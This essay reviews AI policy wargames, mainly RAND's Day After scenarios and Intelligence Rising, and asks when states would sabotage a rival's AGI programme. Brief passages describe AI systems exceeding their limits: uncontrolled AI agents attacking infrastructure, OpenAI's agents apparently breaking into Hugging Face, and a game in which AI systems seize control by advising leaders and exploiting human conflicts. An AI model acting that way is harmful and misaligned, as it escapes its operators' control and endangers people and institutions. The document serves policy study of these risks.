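Before the session, the organisers write a scenario with two turns and recruit 10 to 16 people for their careers and knowledge. The players don't have to prepare. Each takes a seat on the committee and represents that post's interests, but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the discussion. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present, so players can draw on what they know about American politics and allies.

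In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on a crisis, using invented intelligence reports and public information, and answers questions. The facilitator then leads the players through their objectives, the options and the possible consequences. Their fictional staffs have already prepared some courses of action for them to discuss. At the end of the turn, the players settle on advice to the President.

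In the second turn, the clock jumps forward, by a week in one scenario, and the players receive a new inject in which the crisis has usually become worse or taken an unexpected direction. The committee discusses it and advises the President again. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first recommendation. In some sessions the players also "backcast", or consider what the government could have done beforehand to prevent or soften the crisis.

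Notetakers record the discussion. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario and publish an after-action report. They look for the issues on which the players' decisions depended, the capabilities players wished they had, and the "playbooks", or plans, they wished had already been written. The reports sometimes give the number of runs in which a subject came up, but seldom the number of players who took each side.

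Smith and colleagues explain that RAND chose this design because they think government policy on AGI is unlikely to be made mainly in advance and will more probably develop through crises. An exercise can show officials what they would lack in a crisis. Rich Girven, who writes for RAND about the series, describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". A short session that needs no preparation is also easier to repeat with busy people.

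The prepared courses of action probably influence the results. If the list includes sabotage, the committee will spend some of its two hours discussing it, though it might never have thought of sabotage on its own. To learn whether officials would propose intervention unprompted, a planner would have to compare runs with and without the list.

The players have not always sat on such a committee. In the four runs of Robot Insurgency that Smith and colleagues report, only seven of the 50 players were current or former principals, and ten were current or former government staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, all the players were current or former officials, while in another, junior analysts filled nine of the 12 seats.

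By October 2025, Girven had counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, or 13 to 14 players in a typical run. RAND claims on a later web page, *"Day After" AGI Games*, to have run "hundreds" of simulations, but its published reports account for fewer. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 games, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers another set of 26, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17. At least one scenario appears in both sets of 26, so adding the totals could count some sessions twice. Many of these games are about unemployment, energy or AI systems that escape control. Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise come closest to addressing when the United States would act against a Chinese programme.

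### Two Moonshots

In Two Moonshots, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company tells the government that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks for direct support. RAND ran the scenario six times, which would mean between 60 and 96 players if the sessions were the usual size.

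In this scenario, China has a plan and a budget but has not achieved anything yet. The only claim of a breakthrough comes from an American company that wants the government's help. Predd and colleagues found that players had to judge the truth of technical claims before anything else, including whether $200 billion would buy AGI in a year and whether the company had built what it said it had. The players wanted the government to be able to answer such questions about laboratories at home and abroad.

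Much of the debate was about how to speed up American AI development. Players discussed what was holding American companies back, and often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also considered giving AI companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. These measures would strengthen the American programme without interfering with China's, though China might still find them threatening. Other players went further and recommended acting to counter China's progress.

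In these runs, players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive action. Predd and colleagues also report that players' views of the advantage affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China harder to control, and that the aggressive responses would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. Believing in a first-mover advantage therefore raised the stakes and left less time to check whether the belief was right.

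In the threshold formula, a first-mover advantage is part of L, the loss from coming second, so the players' reasoning was largely consistent with the formula. But the exercise can't establish that the belief caused the recommendation. Someone who already wanted a tough line on China might find the first-mover argument attractive because it supported that line. To test this, organisers could tell half the groups that the advantage would last for years and the other half that it would last for months, then see whether their recommendations differed. The players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly how long the advantage would last.

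Players also disagreed about which danger mattered most. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to accelerate the American programme or hinder the Chinese one. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an entente with China. In the formal models, fear of losing control of AI could support either a deal or an attack on the rival's programme. In Two Moonshots, it led players towards a deal. The second turn may have encouraged this, since the company claiming to have the dangerous system was American.

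Acceleration can also cause domestic problems that a cabinet worried about China might overlook. In RAND's later games about the economy, players found that adopting AI faster to keep pace with China could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down risked losing ground abroad, and they found no easy way to avoid both.

### Cyber Surprise

In Cyber Surprise, the players face something that looks much more like a rival's breakthrough. RAND held six sessions in 2025 and reported on them in March 2026. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes the scenario and the main results.

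US intelligence learns that China has developed a system called LING MAO, which can automate software engineering tasks such as analysing code, writing it and repairing its weaknesses. As China switches the system on, the United States begins to lose access to Chinese networks it has been able to enter for years, because the flaws American spies relied on are disappearing at unprecedented speed.

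Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan suffers crippling disruptions just before a major typhoon, which threatens its communications and semiconductor production. The evidence points towards Beijing but is inconclusive. The Chinese state could have ordered the attacks, the AI could be acting outside its operators' control, or someone else could be exploiting the confusion.

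*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* reports that players were strikingly willing to escalate. Many argued for sabotaging LING MAO or for using their remaining access to Chinese networks before they lost it. Some raised the possibility of an intelligence operation to acquire the model. Several described the situation in "use-it-or-lose-it" terms. They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power, and some thought this justified taking risks even if China might retaliate.

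The threshold formula partly supports this reasoning. In the earlier example, the threshold for immediate action fell to 25 per cent once the opportunity was certain to disappear.

But the repairs that are closing the window for sabotage also make sabotage less likely to succeed now. If LING MAO had already fixed enough flaws to halve the chance of success, to 20 per cent, the threshold for acting now would go back up to 50 per cent. Players who thought only about the closing window could therefore become too eager to act. They would also need to know how much of their access still worked, and the intelligence agencies might be unable to tell them in the middle of the crisis.

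Sabotage would also probably reveal the remaining access to Chinese networks and end it. The players felt largely blind because they lacked reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do, and that access was presumably one of the few ways to find out. Even if the United States had to "use it or lose it", it would therefore still have to choose between disrupting the system and learning whether disruption was necessary.

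Acquiring a copy of the model could help American companies catch up and would let the government see what it was facing. China might not regard this as more moderate than sabotage, even though its system would keep working, because a defender who finds an intruder in a network can't easily tell whether the intruder came to copy something or to break it.

The players also did not know how far comparable American models had progressed, which is surprising because that information was in their own country. It matters because the possible loss would be much smaller if an American company was three months from building an equivalent of LING MAO than if the nearest competitor was three years away. Officials could reduce this uncertainty before any crisis through arrangements with American AI companies.

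The newsletter's account of Cyber Surprise uses "many" and "several" instead of numbers, so it is unclear how the sessions divided. The organisers also wrote a scenario in which American access vanished within days, so the players' sense that they were running out of time is unsurprising. Their willingness to escalate while still unsure who had attacked them is more informative. The crisis began with a purely defensive act, China's repair of its own software, which a player representing Beijing would surely have pointed out.

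### Attribution

Robot Insurgency, another Day After scenario, focuses on who was responsible for an attack. A huge cyberattack hits the United States through autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. The players are not told in the first turn who carried out the attack.

RAND ran the scenario four times over two months in 2025. In every run the players argued about who was responsible, and Smith and colleagues found that the players' preferred response depended on whom they held responsible.

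| Suspected culprit | Response the players favoured | What they wanted from China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | They would be confronting it |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Membership of the coalition |
| AI agents that nobody controls | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Rapid, close cooperation |

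The players regarded these responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close cooperation against a rogue AI. A wrong guess about the attacker in the first turn could therefore do damage that learning the truth later would not repair. In the second turn, set a week later, the committee learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. In all four runs, the players then wanted China's help.

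Waiting to find out who was responsible also seemed dangerous. Players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive action, even if that action was itself disruptive. They partly avoided this dilemma by looking for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. None of these steps involved attacking anyone abroad, so a committee could take them on the first day and decide about retaliation once it knew more.

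Smith and colleagues plan to give some future players the ability to analyse and attribute the attack rapidly. This should show how useful faster attribution is. If players with this ability still disagree about how to respond, governments will need more than better forensics.

A real case in July 2026 took about as long to resolve as the fictional one. Someone broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published the following month, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own AI agents had likely carried out the attack. That was a week after the attack ended, and for most of that week OpenAI had apparently not known that its software was responsible. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China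 War — and No One Seems to Care*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed incidents in which their software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests.

The Hugging Face case doesn't fit neatly into the table because the agents belonged to a known company, but nobody has suggested that the company wanted them to attack. Players in Robot Insurgency anticipated this problem when they asked for a way to tell an accidental attack by an AI agent from an intentional one. A president who traced an attack to a Chinese laboratory would still not know whether anyone in China had ordered it.

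OpenAI was also willing to announce what it had found. Suppose a Chinese company discovered, a week after an attack on American banks, that its own AI agents were to blame. The Chinese government would have to decide whether to admit it, and the US government whether to believe it was an accident. Both decisions would be much harder than OpenAI's, especially if American forces were already moving.

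#### A false report about a Chinese ship

Intelligence can be wrong about more than attribution. In September 2026 CNN reported that the US military had prepared the previous spring to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. An analyst at Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's cargo, and the chatbot wrongly identified the material as components for a nuclear weapons programme.

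Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the fullest retelling of CNN's story. According to four of CNN's sources, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials discovered the mistake only when they looked more closely at the report shortly before the operation. The analyst had used AI a second time to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report, which military decision-makers are used to trusting.

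How close the two countries came to war is much less certain. The claim that AI almost started one, which appears in Biddle's headline and in nearly the same words from one of CNN's sources, is a judgement about what China would have done after a boarding that never took place. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Biddle, Ynet and Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) all relied on CNN, so they do not independently confirm its report. If CNN's sources are right, the United States came close to boarding a Chinese ship by force because of an error.

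The episode exposes a weakness in the exercises, although it had nothing to do with a Chinese AI breakthrough. Players in a Day After session can ask the expert who briefs them to clarify a report, and they may doubt what it implies. They have much less reason to suspect that the report itself results from a mistake, because the organisers wrote it for them. An exercise could include a convincing report that later turns out to be false. Organisers could then see whether players who favoured quick action had asked where the report came from. Bypassing the government's procedures, as some players in Two Moonshots wanted to do, would have left less time for the late second look that stopped the boarding.

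### When American AI is the target

In the Societal Warfare games, someone attacks the American players' AI, whereas in the previous exercises the players decided whether to act against someone else's. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports on seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players, who included former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers, again sat as the Principals Committee.

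The scenario begins with a Chinese influence campaign that exploits Americans' real grievances about AI, including lost jobs and fears about safety. It escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States. The players had trouble distinguishing protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack. They also struggled to decide who was responsible and how to respond soon enough for their decisions to be useful. They suspected that ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would be too weak or too slow.

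They concluded that the Chinese messages did not need to be convincing to work, because their recipients already distrusted the government and AI companies. This makes attribution harder still, since an American who damages a data centre may have read Chinese propaganda but may also have had reasons of his own. Even if the committee knew everything about the Chinese campaign, it might not be able to determine how far China was to blame for a particular attack.

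The games are also relevant to MAIM. Slow attribution makes retaliation harder to justify, which makes the threat of sabotage more believable. But a government that can't tell sabotage from an angry protest won't learn that its rival wants it to slow down. It may even conclude that the rival has started a campaign to destabilise the whole country, and respond accordingly. Deniable sabotage might therefore delay an AI programme without deterring the government from continuing it.

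China's motive in the scenario also differs from the one MAIM assumes. China is trying to destabilise the United States from within, and the data centres are one of several kinds of target. The exercise would test MAIM more closely if China attacked them because it feared an imminent American breakthrough, particularly if only some players knew about the breakthrough.

RAND's recommendations include faster attribution, clearer escalation strategies, and joint attribution and response with allies. The players also noticed that state and local officials might be the first to face such a campaign, with no clear way to reach federal agencies. Local police could still be treating an incident as vandalism after the Principals Committee had begun discussing it as a foreign attack.

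### A Canadian workshop

The United States is one of the few countries that could seriously consider stopping a Chinese AI programme. Most governments would have to accept whatever the leading powers did. On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, examined the problem from that position in a full-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank.

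*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) summarizes an event with about 30 participants, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They received a background paper in advance and spent part of the day in smaller groups. They compared several possible worlds in 2030 and asked what governments should do now to prepare for them, rather than playing a cabinet in the middle of a crisis, as they would in a Day After exercise.

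The organisers built those worlds from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. This gave them five scenarios. In the mildest, AI stalls at roughly its present level. In another, advanced AI that falls short of AGI spreads widely and makes society vulnerable to breakdown. The other three involve artificial superintelligence (ASI). In the first of these, several rivals have controllable ASIs. In the second, one actor has the only one, and in the third, nobody can control the ASIs that exist.

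Cass-Beggs and da Mota see a risk of global tyranny in the scenario with a single controllable ASI, and they do not limit this risk to Chinese ownership. A simulated US cabinet will tend to see an American lead as the solution, but a Canadian official has to consider that a lead held by any one country, even a close ally, could be dangerous. The report therefore calls for checks that would keep any single country or global faction from controlling such systems.

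Most of its recommendations depend on cooperation. It calls for the leading AI powers to negotiate arms-control agreements, and for everyone to prevent the development of AGI or ASI anywhere until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. But Cass-Beggs and da Mota also suggest that governments consider protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation" to reduce the chance of sudden or unintended escalation, and they cite MAIM in a footnote. This is a more cautious use of sabotage than the American players had in mind in Cyber Surprise. Their rush to act before they lost access would be hard to reconcile with a protocol meant to make each side's moves predictable.

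The workshop did not resolve what should happen if a leading power refused to cooperate. Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise other governments to lay the foundations for agreements that the AI powers could join later. That may be all a country like Canada can do, but it doesn't explain how anyone would stop a state determined to build ASI in the meantime. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also say that not every participant necessarily agreed with the report.

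European officials have also used the Day After method. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of a cabinet. Organisers could give such groups the Cyber Surprise scenario and ask what they would do if the US government told them it was about to sabotage a Chinese system. This would show how allies might respond, which an American committee does not learn by listing "consult allies" among its actions.

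### Nobody plays China

The same is true of adversaries. In all the Day After exercises described here, the players are on one side and the organisers have written the second turn in advance. If a committee advises the President to sabotage LING MAO, nobody determines whether the operation succeeds, and no Chinese player gets the chance to retaliate or explain. The next inject would arrive just the same if the committee had recommended a telephone call to Beijing. (Whether prepared injects can represent a real surprise is a separate problem.)

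Players can therefore badly misjudge the risks of intervening without finding out. The discussion may show how likely they think a Chinese breakthrough is and how much harm they think it would do. It can also show whether they expect sabotage to work and how they expect China to respond, but nothing in the exercise tests those guesses. It is unclear which way this biases the recommendations. Some players may be bolder because no one can retaliate, while others may hold back because they imagine a fiercer response than a live opponent would choose.

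The exercises also leave peaceful options untested. All four Robot Insurgency groups thought a back channel to China would help against a rogue AI and wanted the government to set one up ahead of time, but no one played China in the exercise. A Chinese official who received such a call during a cyberattack might suspect a trick, or might demand that American forces stand down before any cooperation began. The players never had to decide whether to accept such a demand.

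In the exercise that CSIS held for members of Congress on 21 July 2026, an AI agent played the opponent, Beijing. The scenario began in the summer of 2027, with the Chinese military effectively quarantining Taiwan and US intelligence detecting preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that American forces would need. Beijing wanted to delay the American deployment and create political pressure inside the United States, so the members had to consider how an adversary with its own aims would respond to each of their moves. The agent was trained on doctrine and past cyber operations, which are a reasonable basis for predicting how China might attack transport networks. They would be a poorer guide to how its leaders would respond to an American attack on a Chinese AI laboratory, since there is no public record of such an attack.

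## Games in which both rivals develop AI and can attack each other

In a game with a live team on each side, players who choose sabotage find out how the rival team responds. The rival team may retaliate, hide its work or offer a deal, and it may have been planning its own attack.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, began a series of planning meetings on AGI in 2022, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. Officials from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, among others, met in the White House Situation Room and tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves in an AI race, partly by "playing them against each other". The details are classified, and Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended, so outsiders have to learn from games run by think tanks and academics.

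### Breakwater

RAND's Breakwater is the published game most directly about intervention. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* introduced it in April 2026. Its designers worry that the United States or China might intervene against the other's AI industry to keep its rival from reaching AGI first or to secure a lead for itself. A country that is already ahead could have the second motive, whereas MAIM and most other arguments about intervention start from the country that is behind.

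The designers want to answer three questions. Under what conditions would competitors take preventive action to slow a rival? How do beliefs about the course and timing of AI development affect players' strategies and the risks they accept? What makes the competition more or less stable over time?

Players in RAND's cabinet exercises gave different advice depending on how much time they thought they had. Organisers who want to find the threshold for intervention should therefore ask players about their timelines before the game starts, or give everyone the same timeline.

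RAND describes the results of the early plays as "initial observations and hypotheses". Suppose a team expecting AGI soon attacked its rival, while a team expecting it later did not. That observation would suggest the hypothesis that short timelines make states more likely to attack, but it would not establish it, since the two teams might also have differed in temperament or in their luck in earlier turns.

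Breakwater also has a narrower subject than Tsunami, an earlier RAND game. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a simulation in which national leaders have to develop AGI and bring it into their societies while facing economic, military and cultural problems.

### The rules of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising has a much longer record. Researchers from Oxford and Cambridge first tried a free role-play about AI strategy in July 2017, and the designers date Intelligence Rising to 2018. At first, players usually chose their own roles and could do almost anything, and a facilitator decided the results. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, reported more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. This freedom made it hard to find patterns across games, and in 2019 they and several collaborators developed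 a version with fixed rules.

The designers call it a tabletop exercise, but it has opposing teams, so it is a wargame in the sense used here. There are usually four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. The players on the American company's team can lobby the US government, refuse to help it or deceive it, whereas in a Day After exercise the organisers script the company's part.

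Each turn represents about two years. The teams negotiate, and then each chooses two policy actions, ranging from a treaty proposal to a military strike. The teams also assign their AI researchers, known as "talent", to projects. They make these decisions without knowing the others' choices, and can keep some of their own secret. The facilitator then works out the results of all the moves at once. A game lasts four to five hours, Gruetzemacher told Axios in *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), and attempts to make it much shorter have not worked.

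Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances players need before they can attempt others. The designers call the two kinds of system at the top radically transformative AI, because they would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. One is AGI, which in this game means a system that pursues goals. The other is a comprehensive set of AI services that could together do as much as AGI without a central goal-driven agent.

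Dice decide whether projects and attacks succeed. In the version that Avin and colleagues describe, a research project gets one die for each unit of talent. In a set of slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a five or a six counts as a success. If a single success is enough, one die gives a team a 33 per cent chance, three dice give it 70 per cent and seven give it 94 per cent. A team that has saved up its resources can therefore attack with a good chance of success and a fair idea of the odds, whereas no real government would know q, the chance that its sabotage would work, nearly so well.

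According to the slides, each team has scores for military ("hard") power, "soft" power, cyber power and budget. A team wins if one of its scores stays three points above every other team's for a full turn, or if it safely develops a transformative system. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if any team develops such a system without enough safety work.

### What the facilitators remember from 43 games

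*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Its evidence comes mainly from the memories of the three people who ran the games, all of whom had helped to design them. These facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, but they completed only 17. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator their own forms to refresh their memory, and each then separately listed recurring storylines, strategies and behaviour. Saeri then led a session in which the three sorted similar answers into twelve labelled groups.

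This is a sensible way to collect impressions from experienced people but a poor way to measure how often something happens. A facilitator is probably more likely to remember a game that ended in a nuclear exchange than one in which four teams quietly negotiated. The three had also exchanged lessons throughout the period, so their recollections are not independent.

Some of the twelve patterns concern domestic or commercial matters, such as companies competing for researchers and governments making policy too slowly. The table lists the events most relevant to intervention, the rules that most affect them, and their frequency where Gruetzemacher and colleagues give one.

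| Event | How often it happened | Relevant rule |
|---|---|---|
| A team steals AI models or research secrets | Among the most common events in all games | Teams can spend cyber power in secret |
| The side in second place attacks to stop the leader | "Quite a few games" | The first team to develop transformative AI safely wins |
| China takes Taiwan's chip factories by force | About a third of the most recent games | Chips increase a team's research capacity |
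| Someone breaks an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly | Usually, in the few games with such an agreement | The facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply |
| A state uses nuclear weapons | A few games | Hard power can slow a rival |
| A team delays deploying transformative AI because of safety concerns | Never | The facilitator offers this choice in almost all games |

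The facilitators nicknamed the second pattern "bad losers". In a typical case, China and Tencent learn from published research or spying that Alphabet is pursuing transformative AI. They launch a joint cyber operation to halt the work, or at least to be able to steal the result if Alphabet succeeds. Sometimes the Americans are behind and attack China. Either way, the trailing side tends to wait until the leader is close to success, which gives the trailing side better evidence but less time to decide.

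Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the trailing side feels justified in attacking because it sees the leader's system as a threat to its existence as an independent state. The facilitators often saw a trailing state start a conflict even after the players had done a great deal of safety work, because it did not want its rival's values locked in permanently. A government that reassured its rivals only about accidents would therefore fail to address one of their main reasons for attacking.

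The facilitators concluded that states need to guarantee each other's autonomy before anybody develops such a system. In the threshold formula, this would reduce L, the loss from coming second. But they admit that it is hard to see what would stop the winner from breaking the agreement. They suggest building technical safeguards into the AI systems and having each side verify the other's, which would need unprecedented cooperation on the most sensitive technology either country had. This is again the problem of whether a rising rival's promises can be trusted, which the games did not solve.

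Players were much more willing to use cyber power than military force, which they seemed to think broke more norms. This is consistent with Stokes's hope that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. But the facilitators found that building up cyber power could destabilise a game more than building up armed forces, perhaps because teams could do it in secret. Players often discovered near the end that a rival had stolen the results of all their work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider such thefts among the most likely triggers of a conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race. If they are right, the expected cost of a cyber operation, C, depends heavily on its timing, because an operation that a victim would tolerate early in a race could start a war near the end.

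Military conflict never improved the final stage of a game. It destroyed data centres and safety work, killed or scattered researchers, and gave the survivors a strong reason to deploy whatever they had. An attack can therefore make an accident more likely, even if the attacker intervened because it feared one. The basic threshold formula does not include this effect, and a planner worried about misalignment would have to add it to C.

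#### Who played, and whom they played

The players were not representative of officials. Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very interested in AI risk. Courses, student groups and academic groups accounted for 22 of the other 38. At least 39 games included some players who had expert knowledge of AI or AI governance, or who were training to work in those fields. Twenty-one games were held in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China.

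The facilitators report that the Chinese team tended to take AI safety at least as seriously as the American team did, and behaved more consistently. But the players in these games came mainly from the United States and Europe and were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. The result may largely reflect how people who worry about AI safety imagine a competent government that does not hold elections.

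Every two turns, dice decide a US presidential election, with adjustments for circumstances such as unemployment. The facilitators found that a change from a Democratic president to a Republican one usually disrupted trust and agreements, and Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race was "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". But they also found that even American players were not good at switching from playing one party's president to playing the other's. Players who exaggerated the new president's hostility to earlier agreements would make elections look more destabilising than they are. However well the players act, a rival still has to consider whether the next American president will keep a promise.

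### One game from start to finish

In one online game, a treaty to restrain AI research ended in a Chinese attack on Alphabet and an American nuclear strike. Two people played the United States, and one person each played China, Tencent and Alphabet. The facilitator and three of the players later wrote down what they had done and why.

China began with five points of cyber power and the United States with four. China's player, who had played before, decided in the first turn to build up this advantage secretly, since other countries would have trouble tracing it. He expected his opponents to be kind people who wanted AI to turn out safely, and he planned to exploit that. In public, he complained that AI was advancing too fast for the world's security and asked the United States and Alphabet to share their technology.

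The Americans' main fear at this stage was an unsafe race. Over about six years of game time they negotiated the Singapore Agreement, under which the United States would police Alphabet, China would police Tencent, and all safety research would be public. But companies controlled by the facilitator had not signed and kept improving their systems. The Americans' draft had also required China to promise not to hack anyone and to give up a point of cyber power. China's player left this requirement out when he posted a revised version, and the American player, under pressure to finish before the end of the turn, signed without noticing. Meanwhile, American and Chinese ships had sunk each other near Taiwan. China backed down because the facilitator would not otherwise let the AI negotiations continue.

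The Americans then realised that China was about to win the game through its lead in cyber power. They agreed to ignore Alphabet breaking the treaty to develop autonomous cyber weapons, which would have kept China from winning. But Alphabet's player was worried that companies outside the treaty were still advancing. He reasoned that if somebody was going to build AGI, it should be the company that had the most talent and had done the most safety research. He pursued human-level decision-making instead of cyber weapons, and did so openly because he had not understood how to act in secret. The Americans were appalled, but they had already used both their actions and did nothing in the two minutes they had left.

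China's player knew that Alphabet was violating the treaty and had one step left before AGI, which would probably end the game. The facilitator told him privately that other countries would condone military action. He used three points of hard power to attack Alphabet's headquarters in California, and seven points of cyber power to damage its servers and hold off the American military. The attack left Alphabet with a single unit of talent for its attempt at AGI, and the attempt failed.

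Nearly everything in the threshold formula favoured attacking. China's player had little doubt about the danger, p. His loss, L, would have been the whole game, and he would have had no later chance to prevent it. He had reason to think C would be low. His chance of success was also good. If Alphabet had started with five units of talent and needed one success, losing four units would have cut its chance of reaching AGI from 87 to 33 per cent.

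He was wrong about the consequences. American voters, partly because of the crisis, had elected a populist president, who retaliated with strategic nuclear weapons on a larger scale than China's original attack. But China's cyber forces were widely distributed and kept their decisive lead. China spent years checking a transformative AI system before deploying it. A dice roll determined that the system was safe, and the Chinese government used it to establish communist rule over the world. The facilitator assumed that most other countries were largely unharmed.

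This ending is hard to believe. A country that had just suffered a strategic nuclear attack could hardly spend years on careful testing, and other countries would have suffered too. If Fearon is right that AGI would not remove the threat of nuclear retaliation, that threat should have deterred China from attacking California. China's player himself thought real politicians would find it less obvious that Alphabet was about to build AGI.

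The events before the attack are more plausible. The Americans broke the treaty for a limited and, in their view, defensive purpose, but they could not control what Alphabet did with the opportunity. China could not know that they had approved only cyber weapons. It saw only that the country responsible for policing Alphabet had let the company pursue AGI. A real government that relied on a private company to carry out a secret programme could easily be in the same position, and its explanation would sound like an excuse to its rival.

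The motives for the attack were also mixed. China's player thought stopping Alphabet served international security, but he also saw the attack as a good opportunity to weaken the United States, and the broken treaty gave him a justification that was hard to dispute. He might have attacked earlier if he had found another excuse that other countries would accept, so a planner who recorded only the move could be wrong to conclude that the threshold was imminent AGI.

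### An "Optimal China"

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has a tabletop exercise in which one player represents the AI systems, whose goals come from a range of possibilities, some aligned with people's intentions and some not. In a variant called "Optimal China", Chinese leaders are competent and very worried about losing control of AI, but find American dominance unacceptable. The game begins about nine months before superintelligence. The account below comes from one player's report of one run, so it is only an example of what can happen.

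China wanted a treaty to pause AI development but had very little to offer. The Americans had more computing power and more international influence, and did not care enough about the risk of an AI takeover to want a deal. Even if China was ahead on safety and put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, it could still be in a weak position. The AI systems won easily, having become advisers to everyone of strategic importance and used conflicts between people to advance their own goals.

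The player had earlier played another variant, in which a worried and competent US government led the effort to pause and people stayed in control. In that game, China would have lost the race without a deal, so it was happy to accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the benefits. It made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. The two games suggest that the trailing country's concern about safety may do little to bring about an agreement if the leading country does not share it. In the terms of the earlier models, the Chinese leaders in "Optimal China" wanted to play a coordination game, but the United States did not think it was in one.

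In the "Optimal China" run, non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed data centres and removed much of the world's computing power. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, became much more important as a result. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan's factories add 3 a month. If strikes destroy 60 units, a month of Taiwan's production rises from 3 per cent of the world's stock to 7.5 per cent. Whoever controls the factories can then rebuild faster relative to everyone else, so both rivals have more to gain from seizing or defending them.

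The player did not say who launched the missiles or what they knew at the time, so the run can't help locate an intervention threshold.

### What the players decided and what the rules decided

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising are confident that falling behind makes players more willing to take risks, and the game that ended in nuclear war partly supports this. The United States was behind in cyber power when it let Alphabet break the treaty, and China was behind in AI when it attacked. But Alphabet, the leader in AI, also took an enormous risk because it feared being overtaken. In "Optimal China", the trailing state was, if anything, too timid, and one person involved in the exercise thought China should have played more aggressively, starting with a push for an early deal. So players do not attack merely because they are behind; they also need the means, which China had been accumulating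 since the first turn of the nuclear game.

The rules on winning probably explain much of the aggression in Intelligence Rising. A team that lets its rival safely develop transformative AI loses the game, so the rules are built on the first-mover advantage that Fearon and others dispute. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the game is implicitly zero-sum. An American player in the nuclear game wished that the teams could all win together, and found that he kept compromising on cooperation for a slim chance of winning. The games can show how people behave once they believe that coming second is intolerable, but players have no chance to discover that it isn't. Organisers could run the same scenario but allow a shared victory, and see how many trailing teams still attack.

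The limited length of the games also encourages conflict. According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, players can expect four to six rounds. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so a team that attacks or secretly breaks an agreement then faces no consequences. In the repeated game by Abraham and colleagues, restraint gets harder as the chance of another round falls, and in Intelligence Rising that chance eventually falls to zero. This may explain some of the conflict that facilitators saw at the end. Organisers could avoid the problem by not telling players when the game will end, or by asking them to play on for a year after somebody builds AGI. Players who believed that AGI would settle everything might still behave in much the same way, because they would consider the contest over once it was built.

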